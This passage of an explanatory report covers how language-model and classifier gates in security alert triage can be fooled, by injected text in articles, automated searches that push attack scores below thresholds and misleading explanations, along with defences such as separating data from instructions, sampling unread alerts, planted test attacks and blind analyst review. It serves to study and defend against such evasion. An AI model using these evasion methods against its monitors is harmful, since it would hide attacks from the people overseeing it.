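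The result also depended on which normal articles were used to set the threshold. With different random sets of 100, one model's gate missed between 24% and 64% of manipulated answers. A team should therefore calibrate on many more examples and measure how many manipulated answers get through, since ranking quality alone is a poor indicator of that.

Strictly separating data from instructions worked much better. The researchers marked where the article began and ended, and put rules for handling it in the system message, a part of the request reserved for the developer. The text written to get past the gate then succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time on the three models. When the same rules came after the question, it succeeded 33% of the time on one of those models. Such rules do not stop false explanations, so in alert triage it is safer to use a gate with fixed limits on which alerts the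 model may close than to replace those limits with a gate.

### Decision models

Decision models, which companies began offering in September 2026, return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, so there is no need to rely on a confidence that a language model writes. Yao and colleagues found that two of these models were harder to mislead than the language models, but the gate still missed most of the successful attempts on news.

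Probabilities from decision models can work well as scores. Kisielewicz and colleagues used such models to screen web requests, with a threshold that sent 5% of harmless requests for closer review. Two of the models, Jev and Clef, sent at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. When the researchers trained ModernBERT on every family except path traversal, it sent only 50% to 81% of path traversal attacks over ten training runs, and gave 37% to 60% of them a probability below 0.05. It sent nearly all of them when its training included that family. Jev and Clef may have been trained on similar attacks, as their makers do not fully disclose their training, but Jev caught all nine exploits published after its release.

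Each service needs its own threshold. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that, at a cutoff of 0.5, Jev flagged 96% to 100% of each attack family, but also 91.8% of the harmless requests in an older synthetic dataset.

A small review budget also makes evasion easier, because it requires a higher threshold. The researchers ran an automated search that altered attacks and had access to Jev's probability after each attempt.

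| Harmless requests sent for review | Detected attacks that the search got below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

Many of the attacks that succeeded at 5% scored only just below the threshold. Jev's answers vary slightly, and when the researchers resubmitted those attacks, it sent them for review 60% of the time. Clef gave the same answers every time, so attacks that got past it once kept getting past it.

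### Ranking uncertain alerts

A single probability does not show how reliable it is. Moran ranks alerts by severity, adjusted for uncertainty:

priority = severity + κ × spread × log₁₀(reliability)

The spread measures uncertainty about the severity, and the reliability, a number from 0 to 1, measures confidence in the detection. The logarithm is zero or negative, so a positive κ lowers the priority of uncertain alerts. On public datasets with deliberately weakened detectors, the method scored 0.9963 for the order of the top 100 alerts, where 1 is a perfect order. Simpler rankings scored 0.8215.

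Ranking uncertain alerts lower saves time when they are mostly noise, but it could help an attacker who can make a detector less confident. With κ = 1, an alert with severity 9, spread 2 and reliability 0.1 gets a priority of 7, below a fully reliable alert with severity 7.5. With κ = 0, the more severe alert comes first. A team could set κ to 0 for alerts whose evidence an attacker may have written. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* instead sends very uncertain alerts to a person, even when they score slightly below the threshold.

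## Checking the alerts that nobody opened

Even a carefully set threshold can be wrong, and the evidence would be in the alerts that nobody reads. In the running example, analysts know that about 8% of the alerts they open are genuine, but they cannot calculate how many attacks they miss because they do not know that the 9,804 unread alerts include four more genuine ones.

Suppose an attacker pushes four of the 16 genuine alerts in the queue below the threshold. The miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the analysts see only that they have 12 genuine alerts that day instead of 16, and the number often varies by four through chance alone. The queue is also slightly shorter and the team records fewer incidents, which a manager might see as an improvement. Hiding a single attack would change these figures even less.

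### What a random sample can show

The most direct check is to read some of the unread alerts. If g of N unread alerts are genuine and the team reads a random n of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one genuine alert is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^g

Checking 300 of the 9,804 alerts gives about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the four. If manipulation had hidden all 20 genuine alerts, the chance would still be only 46%.

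A sample with no genuine alerts proves little. As a rule of thumb, if none of n sampled alerts is genuine, the true share could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, which would mean 98 genuine alerts a day, nearly five times the organisation's actual daily number.

A team that can read 200 alerts a day also can't read 300 extra ones. If it sampled 20 unopened alerts a day, a tenth of its capacity, it would need a year without finding a genuine one to conclude that it misses no more than about four a day. If an attacker hid every genuine alert, a month of such samples would have about a 70% chance of including one, but by then the team would have noticed that its analysts no longer found any attacks.

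### Where to look

A team can find more attacks by sampling where the model's estimated probability of an attack is highest. The unread alerts fall into three bands under the probabilities assumed earlier for the running example. The last column shows the average time a team would take to find one genuine alert if it read 20 alerts a day from that band alone.

| Probability of being genuine | Unread alerts | Genuine alerts among them | Days to find one |
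|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | about 200 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 0.0004 to 0.005 | 600 | 0.8 | 38 |
| Below 0.0004 | about 9,000 | 0.6 | 750 |

A sample spread evenly over all unread alerts would take about four months. It also makes sense to sample more heavily from alert types that could hide a seriously damaging attack, because finding one prevents a larger loss.

However, the bands come from the scores the attacker is trying to change. A small reduction in score leaves the alert just under the threshold, where the team samples more heavily, but an attacker who can lower the score a lot can move the alert into the bottom band, which holds 9,000 others and is hardly sampled. Weighting by severity has a similar weakness, since an attacker can choose an attack that raises only minor alerts.

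Measuring the miss rate also calls for a different sample from finding attacks. The standard rule for estimating a total, known as Neyman allocation, makes the sample from each band proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of alerts in the band and p the share that are genuine. Of 20 alerts a day, that puts about four in each of the upper bands and 12 in the bottom one. The team then has to weight its finds. A genuine alert among 12 from the bottom band stands for 750 alerts, and one among four from the top band stands for 50. Even averaged over a month, a single find at the bottom would add 25 missed alerts a day to the estimate, so the figure would jump around for a long time.

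A sample of unopened alerts is more useful if the reviewer looks at evidence that did not go into the score, because an analyst who rereads only the original alert may repeat the model's mistake. The Hacker News described a check of this kind, in which memory scans found infections that security software had reported as dealt with.

### Below-the-line testing

Banks looking for money laundering already check samples of activity that falls below their alert thresholds. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve crime. Their monitoring software raises an alert when an account or transaction crosses a threshold, and an investigator decides whether to file a report.

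In a below-the-line test, investigators review a sample of cases just under the threshold as if the software had raised alerts on them. If many of these cases lead to reports, the threshold is too high. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* lists this as one of two standard tests of whether a threshold needs to change. Banks can also rerun their rules with different thresholds in a test environment and count the alerts, as the United Arab Emirates central bank describes in *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing*. With both the count and the sample, a bank can estimate how much work a lower threshold would create and how much of that work would be worthwhile.

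These tests need far fewer cases than a search for rare attacks, because many suspicious cases can lie just below a badly set threshold. Justifying a suspicious activity report also requires less evidence than finding that a crime took place, so the rates in banking can't be compared with the share of genuine alerts in a security team's queue.

### The U.S. Bank case

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran such tests for about five years and then stopped them because of what they showed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), one monitoring tool scored account activity each month, added up the scores and raised alerts on the highest totals, up to a fixed number. An account with a high score could go unexamined just because others scored higher. The bank cut the number of alerts from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.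 A second tool applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that usually produced the most.

The caps matched the size of the staff. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and one employee noted that staffing levels alone increasingly determined how many alerts they worked on. In 2009 a compliance officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules.

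From 2007 to April 2012, the bank's investigators reviewed samples of transactions just below the rules' limits. In November 2011, they concluded that, on average, 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a report. The Department of Justice puts the averages between 30% and 80%. At any of these rates, the limits were far too strict. Under the cost rule, a threshold near 50% makes sense only if missing a suspicious case costs no more than twice as much as reviewing it.

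Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank ended the tests instead, and managers hid the caps from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The software's manager also wrote its "validation" reports, which a colleague only read and signed. A below-the-line test is safer when the person running it does not have to pay for the extra investigators it might show are needed.

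Another setting stopped the second tool from flagging an account for 90 days after an alert on that account, regardless of later activity. A later review of three of the rules estimated that in 2013 this setting suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. The regulators blamed the bank's own settings, not manipulation, but a money launderer could have exploited the 90-day gap in alerts from those rules.

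Senior managers learned of the caps in 2014 and hired a consultant to measure their effect. Of 68 accounts that had fallen below the rule limits, the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26, or 38%. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 50%. For the tool that scored accounts, the figure was 21 of 97, or 22%.

The bank then reviewed old transactions, mostly in six-month periods. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, compared with half of the cases in the earlier tests. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the review also covered money transfers and high-risk customers, but cases further below a threshold would probably lead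 to reports less often anyway.

In February 2018, FinCEN set a $185 million penalty for this and other failings, including inaccurate reports on cash transactions. The OCC imposed a $75 million penalty, and the parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. The forfeiture covered much of FinCEN's penalty, so these sums overlap. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

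### Planted test attacks

Sampling is slow because real attacks are rare. A team can create test attacks by running harmless versions of attack steps or replaying recorded ones, then count how many reach a person. Since the team knows about every planted attack, it can measure the miss rate directly.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often attacks reach an analyst. If 16 of 20 planted attacks do, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A team would need about 80 tests before a change and 80 after it to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 60%.

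Test attacks can also disturb the system they measure. Under rarity weighting, frequent tests would lower the weight of the rules they trigger, so test events should stay out of the frequency counts, the baselines and the training data. To tell tests from real attacks, the team should keep a record of tests where the attacker cannot reach it, rather than label the alerts themselves, because an attacker could copy the label.

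The choice of attacks affects the result more than anything else. Canale's pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the 16 types written before the rules were tuned, but only 17% of those of the ten types written afterwards. A team that tested only the earlier types would have believed that it missed about one attack in eight. Testing all 26 types equally would give an average of 61%, which is far from the rate for either group.

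Once the team adjusts its rules to catch an unfamiliar attack, that attack no longer tests how the pipeline handles unfamiliar ones. Someone who does not write the rules should therefore keep adding new types of attack, and the team should report results for those separately. The tests should also include versions with altered fields and misleading explanations, because a pipeline that catches the plain version of an attack may still close the alert for a disguised one.

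Breaking results down by alert type can reveal other weak spots. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. It dismissed only 47.8% of false alarms about malicious files, because the logs held little information about what happened on the machines. More logging might fix that.

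Canale's design replaces occasional audits with continuous testing, including the nightly check with its limit of three standard deviations. If the results vary randomly around a stable average, a team that tracks ten measures this way can expect about five false alarms a year, which is a small burden. However, a test run built only from familiar attacks would keep passing while the pipeline missed new ones.

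### Monitoring the triage system

A team can also check the triage system's statistics for signs of manipulation. This takes less reading than sampling alerts, but each measure produces its own false alarms.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | A shifted baseline, or many altered alerts | New software, a retrained model |
| Alerts delivered to staff | A flood, or a threshold that has moved | Holidays, product launches |
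| Automatic closures by source | Repeated misleading text, an exploited exception | Maintenance, a noisy scanner |
| Changes to suppression rules | An exception that covers an attack | Routine tuning |

Banks often compare score distributions with the population stability index. With a share eᵢ of alerts in score band i during a reference period and aᵢ now, it is

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

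Many banks look for a cause once the index reaches 0.1. If an attacker pushed all 16 genuine alerts in the running example below the threshold, an index calculated with one band above the threshold and one below would be about 0.0001. The index can therefore reveal a broad shift in the scores, but it can't reveal a few hidden attacks.

Counting only the alerts just below the threshold is more sensitive. If the 16 alerts landed there, the count would rise from about 200 to 216. Chance alone moves a count of 200 by about 14 from day to day, so the rise would not stand out on a single day, but it would if it continued every day for several weeks. As with a shifted baseline, the reference period has to stay fixed, or slow changes will go unnoticed.

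The number of delivered alerts is a weak signal by itself. In Canale's test with many harmless new programs, fusion missed nearly all the attacks, yet its false positives hardly changed. If staff always read the top 200 alerts, the number delivered cannot change, so the team should monitor the score of the 200th alert instead. If that score rises, something is filling the queue.

Counting dismissed alerts by machine, account and rule can show when one source has far more than usual. But a test that flags the most unusual 1% of days for each device would give a company with 343 devices, like the one in Canale's simulation, three or four false alarms a day. Flagging only the most unusual 0.1% would cut that to about one every three days, though it would miss smaller changes.

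When a language model closes an alert, it is also worth recording how much evidence the model found. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* strongly links missed attacks to incomplete searches, so alerts closed after a search that found nothing should make up a larger share of the sample.

Suppression rules need particular attention because one change can silence thousands of alerts. In the survey commissioned by the security vendor Prophet Security and reported by Expert Insights, two in five respondents had switched off, or considered switching off, a rule that raised more alerts than they could handle. Before approving such a change, a team can count the past alerts it would have hidden and check whether it would also hide any planted attacks. Systems that learn exceptions automatically may change them too often for a person to approve each change. In that case, the team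 could review only the exceptions that silence the most alerts or cover severe types of alert.

The same staff handle all these warnings. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants classified simulated alarms, of which either 50% or 86% were false. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and a 40% longer median completion time, but recognised real attacks about equally well. A monitor that mostly reports holidays and software updates could make analysts slower and less accurate in their other work.

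### Analysts who see the model's verdict

Reading a closed alert helps only if the analyst is willing to disagree with the model. In October 2026, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on AI investigators, reported that analysts who saw a neural network's verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those without its advice. The claim is probably based on a trial that Bono (2025) carried out at Microsoft and reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, since the figures closely match.

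Bono recruited 167 security analysts, each of whom judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group worked without AI. A second group saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent and a short justification for each email. A third group received its emails in the order the agent suggested but did not know about the agent. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono created some by changing its verdict and writing a plausible justification. Each analyst got one malicious email whose verdict had been changed to harmless and one harmless email whose verdict had been changed to malicious.

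| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% agreed | 82% reached the same verdict |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% made the same error | 48% made the same error |
| Harmless, correct | 86% agreed | 65% reached the same verdict |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% missed the attack | 17% missed the attack |

When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict were 2.7 times as likely to miss the attack as analysts who did not see it. The two groups did not differ significantly on emails the agent called malicious. Analysts therefore seem to have checked "harmless" verdicts less carefully than "malicious" ones, even though Bono had told them that about 5% of the "harmless" verdicts were wrong.

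Bono concludes that people should not review the emails the agent labels harmless, because they mostly agree with it. The trial's main result was that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they read only the ones the agent had flagged. But Bono's conclusion depends on how often the agent is wrong, and an attacker who can mislead the agent chooses which emails it gets wrong.

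The table uses the trial's percentages to show the share of malicious emails that someone would catch under three policies, either if the agent recognised 80% of them or if an attacker had reduced that to 50%.

| Policy | Agent recognises 80% | Agent recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts read only emails marked malicious | 70% | 44% |
| Analysts read everything and see the verdicts | 81% | 71% |
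| Analysts read everything without the verdicts | about 82% | about 82% |

With the more accurate agent, analysts catch almost the same share of malicious emails whether or not they see its verdicts. When an attacker has fooled the agent, analysts catch about 11 more of every 100 malicious emails if the verdicts are hidden. No team can read every alert, but hiding the verdicts also helps when analysts check a sample. If the model had missed four attacks in a sample of closed alerts, analysts who saw its verdicts would recognise about two of them, and analysts who did not would recognise about three.

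Hiding the verdict also leads to more false alarms. Analysts who didn't see it wrongly called 35% of harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw a correct verdict. If the same rates held for alerts, a blind sample of 20 closed alerts a day would produce about seven false reports instead of three. A second analyst would have to check them, and could see the model's reasons while doing so.

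The trial used invented errors, showed each analyst only one of each kind, and tested them on emails rather than network alerts. Still, the pattern appears in other fields. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Senior analysts would probably resist a wrong verdict better than juniors, but would still need blind review.

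Evidence from other fields also supports asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the system's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people without legal training judged the guilt of defendants in invented trials with help from a fictitious AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites similar findings and adds that explanations can increase reliance on a system unless checking them is easier than doing the task alone. A fluent justification for closing an alert may therefore make an error harder to catch.

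Security staff are aware of the problem. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked relying too much on language models as a bigger concern than the models' tendency to invent facts. One said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Another wanted models that err towards false positives, which would protect against missed attacks but add more alerts to the queue.

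*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted verdicts for analysts in a working operations centre. The analysts directly contradicted it on seven tickets, each time closing as benign a ticket it had marked "malicious". Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. So the analysts did not follow it blindly, but none of them changed a benign draft to malicious. Either the assistant missed no attacks or the analysts missed the same ones, and it would take an independent check to find out which.

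Blind review works only if analysts can't tell the sampled alerts from the others. If ordinary alerts arrive with a verdict and sampled ones without, analysts will soon learn that a missing verdict means the model judged the alert benign. The team can avoid this by mixing closed alerts with some that the model escalated, hiding the verdict on all of them, and asking for a decision before revealing it. Planting a few attacks in the same batch would show how often reviewers miss them.

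### Official guidance

Financial regulators give fairly specific instructions on these checks. CBUAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring* asks banks to review their monitoring at least once a year and test it before and after putting it into use. It also asks them to limit who can access the system and have a compliance officer or senior manager approve changes. US banks must arrange independent testing of their anti-money-laundering programmes. Before the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told the industry that it considered it reckless to cap alerts based on staff numbers.

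Guidance on attacks against AI systems is more general. The US standards agency NIST publishes guidelines that classify such attacks and the defences against them, but *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) points out that the guidelines leave each system's owner to decide which risks matter most. ATLAS, a public catalogue from the non-profit MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems, such as evading a model, poisoning its data and flooding it with junk. A team could use it as a checklist for planted attacks, but would still have to work out which techniques apply to its own alerts.

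FRAME is meant to help with that choice. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about how the model works, what a particular attacker could reach and how much harm an error would do. The software then ranks possible attacks by combining the answers with success rates from published research. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and its rankings agreed well with those of experts. For alert triage, such a ranking could help a team decide what to test first, but the team would still need to test its own system, because the published success rates come from other systems.
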